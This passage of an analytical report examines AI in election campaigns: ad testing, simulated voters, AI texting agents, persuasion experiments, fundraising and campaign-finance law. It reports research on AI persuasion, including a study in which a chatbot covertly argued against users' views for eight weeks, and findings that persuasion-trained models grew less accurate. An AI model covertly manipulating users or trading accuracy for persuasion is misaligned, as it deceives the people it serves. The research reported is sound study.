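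A campaign with 5,000 respondents does worse testing 100 ads than testing five, because only 50 people see each ad and chance mostly determines which one scores best. A campaign with 100,000 respondents can make good use of 20 ads, and it gains three times as much as the smaller campaign can at best. AI makes the extra ads almost free for both campaigns, but only the one with enough respondents benefits from them.

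Small tests are more useful when ads differ a lot. If ads varied as much as they did in 2018, testing five of them on 5,000 people would add about 1.1 points to an average of 2.3. A challenger may therefore learn more from a small test by trying very different messages than by asking AI for a hundred versions of the same one.

These effects come from a survey, where people have to watch the ad and answer immediately. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that effects in the field are about 100 times smaller. An ad that moves 1.5 points in a survey would then move about 150 voters in every million. Such effects can still add up if a campaign shows many ads. The researchers' simulations suggest that campaigns should spend more than 10% of their media budgets on experiments. A candidate with $20,000 for advertising would then spend about $2,000 on experiments, which does not buy many respondents.

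Access also depends on party support. Swayable tested ads for Democrats in every US Senate race that forecasters rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, the company says it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. A challenger whom the national party recruited for a close seat can expect this kind of help, but an independent or someone running in a primary for a safe seat usually cannot.

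### Simulated voters

A campaign might simulate a voter by telling an AI model to answer as a 58-year-old churchgoing woman in rural Ohio who voted for Trump, then showing it the text of an ad and asking how she would vote. The campaign repeats this with thousands of profiles and averages the answers. Companies such as Robert Tatterson's sell this as a service, but anyone with access to a chatbot can try it for a few dollars.

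Established campaigns already use the method. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican strategists simulate voters' attitudes to events such as the Iran war, and also use AI to follow opinion on social media. Simulating attitudes to a recent event is difficult because the model's training data may contain little or nothing about it. The model has to predict how people will react from how they reacted to earlier events.

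In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate political and social groups as various kinds of Americans would. Its average ratings were close to those in a large election survey. But the simulated ratings varied less than real people's, and the results changed when the researchers reworded the prompt slightly or asked again three months later.

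Campaigns mainly want to know how opinions will change, which is a separate question. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), which Hewitt also worked on, used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 US survey experiments. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect, and did as well on unpublished experiments that GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

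Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the experiments in the second study were very different from each other, and predicting that a strong argument will beat an irrelevant one is easier than ranking five decent ads for the same candidate, whose effects may differ by half a point. Simulating more voters, even 100,000, reduces random variation in the answers but does not correct a model's errors about how people respond to an ad.

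However, simulated voters do not have to be very accurate to be useful, because small tests on real people are noisy. In the hypothetical campaign above, the results of a test that shows each ad to 1,000 people have a correlation of only 0.3 with the ads' true effects. An equally accurate simulation could rank 100 drafts and gain the campaign about 0.38 points, the same as a test on 100,000 real people. A challenger with no polling budget would then get most of the benefit that a rich campaign gets from paying to test its ads.

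One of the most important open questions about AI and campaign costs is therefore whether current models reach 0.3 on ads this similar. A correlation of 0.85 across varied experiments makes this plausible but does not establish it. Newcomers may also get worse results, because a model's training data probably contains a great deal about a long-serving senator and nothing about a first-time candidate. If Jungherr is right that AI favours common positions, it may also misjudge the people most likely to support a party with unusual views. A model learns what persuades people from past campaigns, so the changes that Hewitt and colleagues found between 2018 and 2020 suggest that its predictions could be out of date for any candidate, new or established.

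For now, simulated voters make more sense as a supplement to real tests than as a replacement. A campaign could use them to narrow 100 drafts to five and then show those five to real people. This would help small campaigns most, because they can afford only one modest test and need to choose carefully what to include. Simulated voters would also help them find confusing or offensive messages, which takes less precision than finding the best one. A rich campaign can do the same and also check the simulation against its own past experiments, which a newcomer does not have.

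### Voter files

Simulated voters cannot replace a voter file, because they do not correspond to real people. A simulation may suggest that retired nurses in a district would like a candidate's health policy, but it does not provide their addresses.

In the United States, candidates can generally get registration lists from election officials, though the price varies widely by state. These lists usually show whether each person voted in past elections. AI can help a small team correct errors in such a list, remove people who have moved and estimate who is likely to vote. Girardin's case for independents is strongest on this last use, because past turnout predicts future turnout well.

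Predicting whom people will support is much harder. Commercial and party databases add phone numbers, consumer data and, most importantly, voters' answers to earlier campaigns. An incumbent may know from years of calls and visits that one household cares about a local hospital and another always wants a yard sign. A party can pass these records from one candidate to the next and withhold them from someone who challenges its own incumbent. AI can estimate what voters might think from their age and neighbourhood, but it cannot give a newcomer the answers those voters gave to earlier campaigns.

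## Canvassing and persuasion by AI

Incumbents and parties collect those answers by talking to voters, which takes volunteers or paid canvassers that newcomers often lack. AI can now hold some of these conversations by text message. In experiments, AI is good at persuading people who are already talking to it, but few voters reply when a campaign texts them.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, used AI chatbots to text voters. He calls himself "personally pretty against AI" in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, and had drafted a proposal to block new data centers that lacked local support. He said using the chatbots was probably his campaign's most complicated decision. He was challenging Riley Moore, a well-financed Republican incumbent in one of the most Republican states, and did not expect Moore to agree to a debate, according to The Intelligencer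 (2026). A candidate in that position has few other ways to reach voters.

### How a texting agent works

Convos is one of several companies that sell AI texting agents. *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* (Campaigns & Elections) reports that Convos sets up the agent with the candidate's biography, policies and event details, which the campaign supplies. A person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when somebody replies, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). Convos advises campaigns to keep the first text to a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its agent answers replies within 30 seconds, in any language. Deseret News (2026) adds that voters can text the number again at any point in the campaign.

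These agents also record what each voter cares about. This lets a newcomer start building the kind of records an incumbent has gathered over years, but only for people who reply.

Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another company in this business, told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, texting 1,000 people would produce 50 to 100 replies and 5 to 20 long conversations. By July 2026 the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. At five minutes each, those conversations would have taken volunteers roughly 2,000 hours, about as long as a full-time employee works in a year.

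Researchers in 2025 paid about five cents per conversation to run a similar chatbot, but sending the texts costs more. At a hypothetical three cents per text and one conversation per 100 texts, a campaign would pay about $3 for each conversation, nearly all of it for texts that nobody answered.

The agent can also make mistakes when it speaks for the candidate. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win serves progressive campaigns, told Javaid that chatbots may give false information and that people can lead them to say "some pretty horrific things". A candidate with no staff to read the conversations may not learn of a mistake until a voter posts a screenshot.

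### What the law requires

US law is stricter about AI phone calls than about AI texts. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month the Federal Communications Commission, which enforces the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so an AI caller that can answer questions is subject to the same rules as a recording.

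A campaign needs people's consent before calling their mobile phones with an AI voice, but it can make up to three such calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent. Recipients of unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly, so 10,000 unlawful calls could cost a campaign $5 million or more. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts do not have to follow the Federal Communications Commission's reading of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A judge could decide that the Act does not cover AI voices, but a candidate with little money would be unwise to rely on that.

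The consent rule favours campaigns that already have supporters. An incumbent can ask thousands of people on an existing list to agree to calls, while a newcomer must first find people to ask. Volunteers can dial the same mobile phones by hand without consent, so campaigns with many volunteers keep their advantage.

Shortly before the ruling, Shamaine Daniels of Pennsylvania became the first candidate to use an AI caller. In December 2023, an AI tool named Ashley made thousands of calls to likely primary voters for her, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world to use* (2023). Daniels lost the primary to Janelle Stelson, a former television news anchor whom many voters already knew. In April 2026, a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents phoning voters to persuade them were still to come. The consent rule is probably one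 reason campaigns have adopted AI texting first.

Under federal law, a campaign needs consent to text voters only if it uses an autodialer. In 2021 the Supreme Court defined this narrowly, as equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns text people on a list, so they usually do not need consent. Javaid reports that California and North Dakota require a campaign to disclose in its first message that the voter is texting with a virtual assistant.

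### What human canvassers achieve

Even an AI agent that matched a good human canvasser might change few votes. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 randomised field experiments on campaign contact, such as visits, calls and post, in US general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Contact early in the campaign sometimes changed people's minds, but the effect wore off before election day.

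Party loyalty is probably the main reason. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where people cannot simply follow a party label. In later experiments during the 2020 presidential race, they found that messages about Biden moved people more than messages about Trump, whom voters already knew a lot about. Most challengers are far less familiar to voters than Biden was.

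AI canvassing should therefore help most in primaries, where voters may have only a few facts by which to judge an unknown candidate. It should help less in a race like Parsi's, where a Democrat had to win over people who usually vote Republican.

Canvassers also remind supporters to vote. In field experiments, in-person visits have consistently raised turnout more than other methods. Texting can raise turnout too, according to Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing. But a reminder does not require a conversation, so AI adds less to it than to persuasion.

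### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

The experiments that Berinsky described to Edsall appeared in Nature in December 2025. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. More than 2,000 people took part before the 2024 US election. After about six minutes, the AI that favoured Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The AI that favoured Trump moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, supporters of the rival candidate moved by about ten points.

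These figures are points on a rating scale, not percentages of voters who changed sides. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 still clearly prefers the same candidate. The larger effects outside the United States fit the idea that people are easier to persuade when their opinions are less settled, but the three countries differ in many other ways.

The same week, Science published a much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that nearly 77,000 people had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Additional training aimed at persuasion could make more difference. It made a small, free model about as persuasive as GPT-4o,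 then one of OpenAI's leading models, so a campaign does not need the most expensive AI. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which is dangerous for a candidate who must answer for every message.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then tested AI against people, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something non-political. Ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points, debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13.

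The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching.

A campaign's AI texting agent is quick, but it has to keep its messages short because few voters want 294 words from a stranger on their phone. Short texts may lose much of AI's edge over good human persuaders, though the agent may still do better than the volunteers a newcomer could realistically recruit. The comparison also leaves out door-knocking, which human canvassers do best, because everyone in the experiment had to persuade by text.

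Incumbents may gain less from their data in canvassing than in advertising. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to the person were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Once a conversation has started, a newcomer with only a basic voter list might persuade almost as well as an incumbent. The same study found no clear gain from interactive messages, although the *Science* study found conversation more persuasive than a single written message.

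### What a persuaded voter costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI is a cheaper way to win votes. In their first experiment, they assigned 5,198 people to a chatbot conversation, a three-minute video of a teacher or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. A second experiment, on three issues, compared chatbots with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds and again found the chatbots no more persuasive. Lin and colleagues report larger effects than video ads typically have, but they compared their results with earlier studies of ads rather than testing ads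 in the same experiment.

Chen and colleagues then spent $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to talk with a chatbot, and 55 people did. Including the cost of running the AI, each conversation cost $3.68. If 5 in every 100 conversations produce a lasting change of mind, each persuaded voter costs $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. Offering people $1 to talk reduced the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, reduced it to $48.

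The researchers assumed that video ads cost $50 per 1,000 views and have only 1% of their survey effect in a real campaign, where people look away or ignore them. The lasting effect then falls from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one vote per 2,000 views, so each persuaded voter costs $100.

Chatbots look cheaper than ads partly because the calculation counts all of the chatbots' survey effect but only 1% of the ads'. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose median estimate was 14%. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance, and the table shows how much it affects the comparison.

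| Share of survey effect kept in a real campaign | Cost per voter persuaded by ads | Cost per voter persuaded by chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Ads 1%, chatbots 100% | $100 | $48–$74 |
| Ads 14%, chatbots 100% | $7 | $48–$74 |
| Ads 14%, chatbots 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |

Ads are cheaper than the cheapest chatbot as long as they keep slightly more than 2% of their survey effect. The true figure may well be near 1%, since Hewitt and colleagues also estimate that ads are about 100 times less effective in the field than in surveys. The last row probably underrates chatbots, because people who choose to chat are at least paying attention, but these estimates do not show that AI is a bargain.

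A small campaign could persuade few people this way. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot more than one message, which is close to Vector Political's rate of one conversation per 100 texts. A House candidate who texted 300,000 voters at three cents each would spend $9,000 and get about 3,000 conversations. If those conversations were as effective as the ones in the first experiment, the candidate would gain 150 votes. That could decide a close primary or a city council race, but rarely a House general election.

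### The gap between experiments and campaigns

Most of these experiments used paid participants, which avoids what Berinsky called the delivery problem, the difficulty of finding voters willing to talk with an AI. Lin and colleagues also told participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that it is unclear whether real campaigns would see the same effects.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that measured this gap in a single group of 3,160 people, recruited to use the researchers' own chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly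 persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

The single conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by 0.034. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points with the conversation and by 1 point with the covert persuasion, and the 1-point shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

One reason for the gap is that many people rarely or never saw the argument. The researchers had chosen a subject that fits easily into conversations about work and money, and they added news stories and suggested questions to encourage such conversations, but 40% of the group never saw a mention of basic income. Adjusting for exposure, however, raised the estimated effect only to 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested more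 openings for the subject saw the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The researchers suggest that a passing mention is a much weaker argument. The covert chatbot devoted a median of 54 words per conversation to basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

A campaign cannot secretly instruct the chatbots that voters already use, but its own texting agent can bring up the election in its first message. Voters who reply have therefore chosen something closer to an open political conversation. But most voters do not reply, and Velez and colleagues suspect that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are often the most politically engaged, whose views are hardest to change. The same could be true of people who answer a campaign's texts.

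For a simple, direct test of an AI texting agent, a campaign could use it to text a random half of its list and later ask everyone on the list how they voted, whether or not they had replied. Researchers do not seem to have published such a test. Until they do, a company's count of conversations is a poor guide to how many votes its agent wins.

### Whether voters will answer

AI does not seem to put people off replying to campaigns. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. Some read that they would talk with a human campaigner and others with a chatbot, and people were equally willing to take part either way. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot,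 perhaps because they would not have to disagree with a person.

But people thought less of the organisation behind the chatbot, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. As with labelled ads, this is a greater danger for a newcomer. Convos says that, in its experience, some people talk more when they know they are texting with an AI. The survey's respondents only imagined the encounter, so its results cannot rule that out. Openly representing one side may also make an AI less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were harder to persuade when they thought the AI was politically biased, and a campaign's own agent obviously is.

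Inexpensive AI conversations with voters may help unknown candidates most, because voters have more to learn about them and they have fewer volunteers whose work the AI would duplicate. Both advantages should matter most in primaries and local races, where a few dozen votes sometimes decide the result.

But every campaign can send these texts. Schneier on Security predicts that AI will lead candidates outside the tightest national races to text voters three times a day too. Some voters are already tired of political texts. Stefanie Party of Cleveland told Javaid that she gets up to five political messages a day and cannot tell who sent them. Campaigns & Elections notes that iPhones can now filter such texts out of the main inbox.

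Suppose voters in a district are willing to have a fixed number of these conversations, and the number of campaigns texting them rises from four to twenty. Each campaign then gets a fifth as many replies on average, so a conversation that cost $3 now costs $15. On Chen and colleagues' assumptions, the cost of persuading one voter rises from about $60 to about $300. An incumbent can move the money to television, but a challenger who chose texting because it was cheap may not be able to afford an alternative. Voters who are tired of the texts may also reply only to candidates whose names they recognise.

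Ordinary campaign texting has already declined in roughly this way. It expanded greatly in 2020, when the pandemic made other contact difficult, and Alter says it worked until campaigns overused it. AI makes each reply more useful but also makes it easier to send too many texts, so the same decline seems more likely than a lasting gain for newcomers. Newcomers who adopt AI texting early, in races where nobody else is texting, could still win a few votes cheaply.

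AI may do more for newcomers by helping human canvassers. Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in campaign technology for the left, describes a congressional campaign in California whose two engineers built a system for canvassing, phone calls and events. The campaign knocked on more than 500,000 doors and made 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. Another tool in the state's primary translated a campaign's material into Spanish or Hindi so that supporters could send it to friends on WhatsApp. A newcomer could do a lot with such tools but would still need enthusiastic supporters to knock on doors.

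## Fundraising and campaign-finance rules

AI helps campaigns with enthusiastic supporters ask them for money more quickly. The few published trials show that it saves fundraisers time, but not that it raises more money overall or helps newcomers more than their rivals. Much also depends on the law, which determines how much one donor can give, what parties and super PACs can spend, and who receives public money. In 2026 the AI industry also became a large political donor, giving mostly to candidates who were already likely to win.

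### What fundraising tools do

Campaigns email and text thousands of people to ask for small donations, and candidates phone richer people to ask for large ones. AI can draft the emails and texts for a fundraiser to correct.

Other software ranks potential donors by how much a call to each would raise on average. It uses past gifts to estimate each person's chance of giving and the likely amount, then multiplies the two. A call to someone with a 2% chance of giving $1,000 raises $20 on average, and a call to someone with a 30% chance of giving $50 raises $15, so the candidate should call the potential $1,000 donor first.

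Charities use similar tools. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a fundraiser at Feeding San Diego whose software suggests donors to contact, such as someone who gave at the same time last year. With it, she can write 40 personalised emails an hour, up from 10. But the software searches the charity's own donor database, and a first-time candidate does not have one.

Before calling a donor, a candidate needs to know what the donor has given before, where they work and how much to ask for. Staff used to look this up, but Schneier notes that DonorAtlas automates collecting this data. A candidate with no staff could therefore make better-prepared calls.

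Federal law prevents newcomers from using AI to turn their rivals' donor reports into fundraising lists. Federal campaigns must publish the names of people who give them more than $200, but no one may use those names to ask for contributions. Candidates therefore buy or rent lists, and AI does not lower the price. In 2019 they routinely paid $2 to $5 for each name on an email list, so 50,000 names would have cost $100,000 to $250,000.

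### Money per hour and money in total

Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, ran some of the first trials of AI-drafted fundraising emails in Virginia in 2023. According to Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024), the group first sent two versions of an email across 16 campaigns, one written entirely by people and one drafted with Google's Bard. That autumn it compared human and ChatGPT-aided versions of 25 emails in four campaigns for the state's House of Delegates. People edited all the AI drafts. Per hour of work, the Bard version raised 3.5 times as much money as the human one, and the ChatGPT versions raised 4.4 times as much as their human counterparts.

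These ratios measure money raised per hour of writing, so they don't show whether the emails raised more in total. If two versions each raise $1,000, but one takes three and a half hours to write and the other takes one, the second raises 3.5 times as much per hour but the same total. Jessica Alter, the group's co-founder, said the Virginia trial was really a test of productivity, according to NBC News' *Technology group hopes to help Democrats win with AI-generated ads and emails*.

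Schneier reports a later, more modest claim from the same group that AI cut the time spent drafting fundraising appeals by a third in the 2024 elections. If the money raised stayed the same, that would multiply dollars raised per hour by only 1.5. To reach 3.5, the emails would also have had to bring in more than twice as much money. The 2023 trials were small, so a few generous donors could have affected the results, or the group may have counted hours differently.

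Other evidence from that period is mixed. An official from Joe Biden's re-election campaign told Fortune (2024) that the campaign's AI-generated fundraising emails sometimes did better than human-written ones. But the email director at Middle Seat, a Democratic firm, said it had not found an AI tool that was worth the cost, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Don’t Worry Donors, Fundraising Email Remains a Human Pursuit*. AI models have improved a lot since then, so this objection is probably weaker now.

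Relative to incumbents, newcomers would benefit more from AI that saves time on fundraising emails than from AI that makes the emails more effective. Suppose an email raises $20 per 1,000 recipients. A challenger with 5,000 addresses raises $100 per email, and an incumbent with 200,000 raises $4,000. If AI saves each of them two hours of work at $30 an hour, both save $60, which is 60% of what the challenger's email raises but only 1.5% of what the incumbent's does. If AI instead makes the email raise 10% more, the challenger gains $10 and the incumbent $400.

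The evidence so far is better for the time savings, which help small campaigns more in relative terms. But $60 does not pay for much, and a challenger's bigger problem is having only 5,000 addresses. Rivals save time too, often with the same software. AAPC's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025) reports that ChatGPT was by far the most popular AI tool among the consultants who responded.

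### More appeals to the same donors

If every campaign can write appeals in minutes, donors will receive more of them. A group of donors might plan to give $100,000 and divide it among campaigns in proportion to the number of emails each one sends. If ten established campaigns send ten emails each and five newcomers have time to send only two each, the newcomers send 10 of the 110 emails and raise about $1,800 each.

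With AI, the newcomers send ten emails each and the established campaigns send twenty each. The newcomers now send 50 of the 250 emails, and each raises $4,000. The total raised has not grown, but the newcomers' share of it has more than doubled. If cheaper campaigning then attracts ten more newcomers, the newcomers raise more as a group, but the amount each one raises falls to about $2,900.

The example favors newcomers by giving them the same mailing lists as everyone else, and it assumes that donors keep reading. In practice, people unsubscribe or report emails as spam, and email providers judge senders partly by how earlier recipients reacted. Since 2024, Gmail has told bulk senders to keep spam complaints below three per 1,000 messages. An unknown candidate who sends hundreds of AI-written appeals to a rented list could easily exceed that limit, and later emails might never reach the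 people who would have given.

Charities may already have this problem. GoFundMe says charities' fundraising emails raised 10% less money than a year earlier. But GoFundMe was promoting AI fundraising tools at the time, and the fall could have other causes.

### Contribution limits and super PACs

In the 2026 elections, one person could give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A candidate therefore needed at least 286 donors to raise $1 million for a primary. An incumbent who has spent years meeting wealthy supporters may be able to find them by phone. A newcomer might instead need 20,000 people to give $50 each, and AI is most useful for this kind of fundraising. Contribution limits stop rivals from relying on a few rich friends, which makes AI more valuable to newcomers.

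Super PACs weaken this effect, since one donor can give them any amount. Elon Musk contributed more than $400 million in the 2026 elections, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). If AI helped a challenger with $200,000 raise an impressive 20% more, the extra $40,000 would be less than a tenth of the amount spent by a super PAC that put $500,000 into supporting the incumbent.

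A candidate's own money goes further than a super PAC's. In the weeks before an election, US broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest advertising rates but can charge super PACs more. Candidates also control the message of the ads they buy.

### Party spending after NRSC v. FEC

Parties used to face a limit on what they could spend in coordination with their own candidates. In 2024 a national party could spend up to $61,800 this way on most House races, and up to between $123,600 and about $3.8 million on a Senate race, depending on the state's population. It could spend any amount independently, but then it could not plan the ads with the candidate.

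The Supreme Court struck down the limits on coordinated party spending on June 30, 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, overruling its own 2001 decision. Republican Party committees had brought the case together with JD Vance. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court now accepts limits on campaign money only to prevent corruption, meaning contributions in exchange for official acts. It found that other rules already do enough to stop donors from using a party to get around the limits on contributions to candidates. These rules require candidates and parties to disclose the contributions they receive, and they count money that a donor directs to a candidate through a party as a contribution to that candidate.

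Now that the Supreme Court has struck down federal limits on coordination, a party can pay for a nominee's message tests, share the results with the campaign and help make the ads, without a spending limit. The law firm Covington (2026) expects spending power to shift toward the national parties. In *NRSC v. FEC*, Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026) expect parties to become more attractive to donors, though they think super PACs will remain popular. The ruling does not change how much individuals can give to parties, according to Akin's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*.

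The ruling should help a challenger whom a major party has recruited for a competitive seat at least as much as it helps a safe incumbent, since parties concentrate their money on close races. It does not help independents, who have no party. A new party gains the same legal right but probably could not afford to spend more than the old limits allowed. The limits covered general elections, so the ruling should matter less in primaries, where many insurgents run.

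### Matching funds and public money

Some governments add public money to small donations, which increases the value of any tool that finds small donors. In New York City's program, a candidate for mayor can receive $8 of public money for every dollar a resident gives, up to $250, so a $50 donation is worth $450. If AI helped a candidate find 1,000 more people to give $50, the campaign would gain $450,000 instead of $50,000, provided it was still below the program's overall cap.

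Incumbents can join such programs too, and candidates must first show some support. A city council candidate, for example, has to raise $5,000 from at least 75 people in the district. Congressional elections have no matching funds. States also cannot give a poorer candidate extra money when a rival spends more. Arizona tried to equalise spending this way, but the Supreme Court struck the scheme down, according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026).

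Many countries pay parties according to their past election results. In Germany, a party receives €1 a year for each of its first four million votes and €0.83 for each further vote, before adjustments for inflation. It also receives €0.45 for each euro that individuals give it, counting only the first €3,300 from each person. To qualify, it must have won at least 0.5% of the vote in the last federal or European election, or 1% in a state election.

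Counting only votes from one federal election, a party with 12 million votes would be due €4 million plus €6.64 million, or €10.64 million a year. A new party with 1.5 million votes, about 3% of the total, would be due €1.5 million even though it had won no seats. A party that had never run would get nothing. (Actual payments can be lower, because the law limits the total for all parties.)

Germany also caps a party's public funding at the amount the party raises itself. If the new party raised only €600,000, it would get €600,000 from the state. If AI helped it raise another €100,000, the state would pay it another €100,000. So the same fundraising tool could be worth twice as much to a small party limited by this cap as to a party with no public funding.

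Public funding that arrives only after a party has won votes does not help with its first campaign. Japan is stricter, funding only parties that have at least five members of parliament, or one member and 2% of the national vote. Under rules like these, AI could help a new party most before its first election, when its rivals have public money and it has none.

### Free and discounted AI services

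Under US federal law, a campaign contribution can be money or a service. If a company charges a candidate less than its usual price, the discount counts as a contribution, and companies cannot legally contribute to federal candidates. An AI company that liked a challenger's policies therefore could not give her a $50,000 system for free.

A free chatbot that anyone can use is different, because its usual price is zero. A company can also offer campaigns the same discounts it gives similar customers outside politics. In 2018 the Federal Election Commission let Microsoft give campaigns extra account security at no additional charge, because Microsoft planned to offer it regardless of party and for commercial reasons. A discount on AI tools for all small campaigns might be allowed on the same grounds, but one for a single party's challengers probably would not.

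A volunteer software engineer can build an AI tool for a campaign in her spare time without it counting as a contribution, and supporters can generally make videos at home and post them online. But a supporter who paid a campaign's $10,000 AI bill would exceed the legal contribution limit. These rules suit insurgents with technically skilled supporters, who can donate work worth far more than the money they could legally give.

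### The AI industry's super PACs

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would regulate them, and two groups of super PACs did most of the spending. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light national rules that override state laws. Its main donors are the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

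The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's calculation from federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). By election day, AI-focused super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to White (2026) in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. That is almost $1.2 million per seat. This money came from the industry, whereas the advertising totals given earlier count ads made with AI, whoever paid for them. Meta separately put $110 million into super PACs, including $45 million to fight state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

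The ads rarely mentioned AI. One that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Such ads give little-known candidates recognition among their party's voters, which is the hardest thing for them to afford. But candidates can't control whether the money arrives or whom it supports.

### The New York 12th District primary

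Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, had sponsored a law that requires AI companies to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan, where the long-serving congressman was retiring. Bores (2026) writes that he learned in November that a super PAC planned to spend "millions" against him, and three weeks later that it would spend at least $10 million.

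*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, while groups that favour AI regulation spent $19 million supporting him. His supporters also raised money from individuals online. In a LessWrong post, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, one supporter repeated their argument that giving to Bores was among the most cost-effective opportunities they had ever encountered.

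Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow assembly member. PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) reports unofficial results of 39.0% for Lasher, 35.0% for Bores and 10.8% for Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy with a large social media following.

Leading the Future could claim a win, but Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law and promised to pursue similar regulation in Congress. He was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. The attacks may even have helped Bores. According to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), the many ads mainly raised his profile in a crowded field. With so much money on both sides, nobody can tell from one result what either side's spending achieved.

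The threat could still discourage other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these super PACs are partly trying to send a signal to other politicians. A state legislator considering a run for Congress may decide against an AI bill to avoid a $10 million advertising campaign against her. If a donor rather than an incumbent kept a strong candidate out of a race, that would be a new kind of scare-off, and counts of wins and losses would not capture it.

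### What the win rates mean

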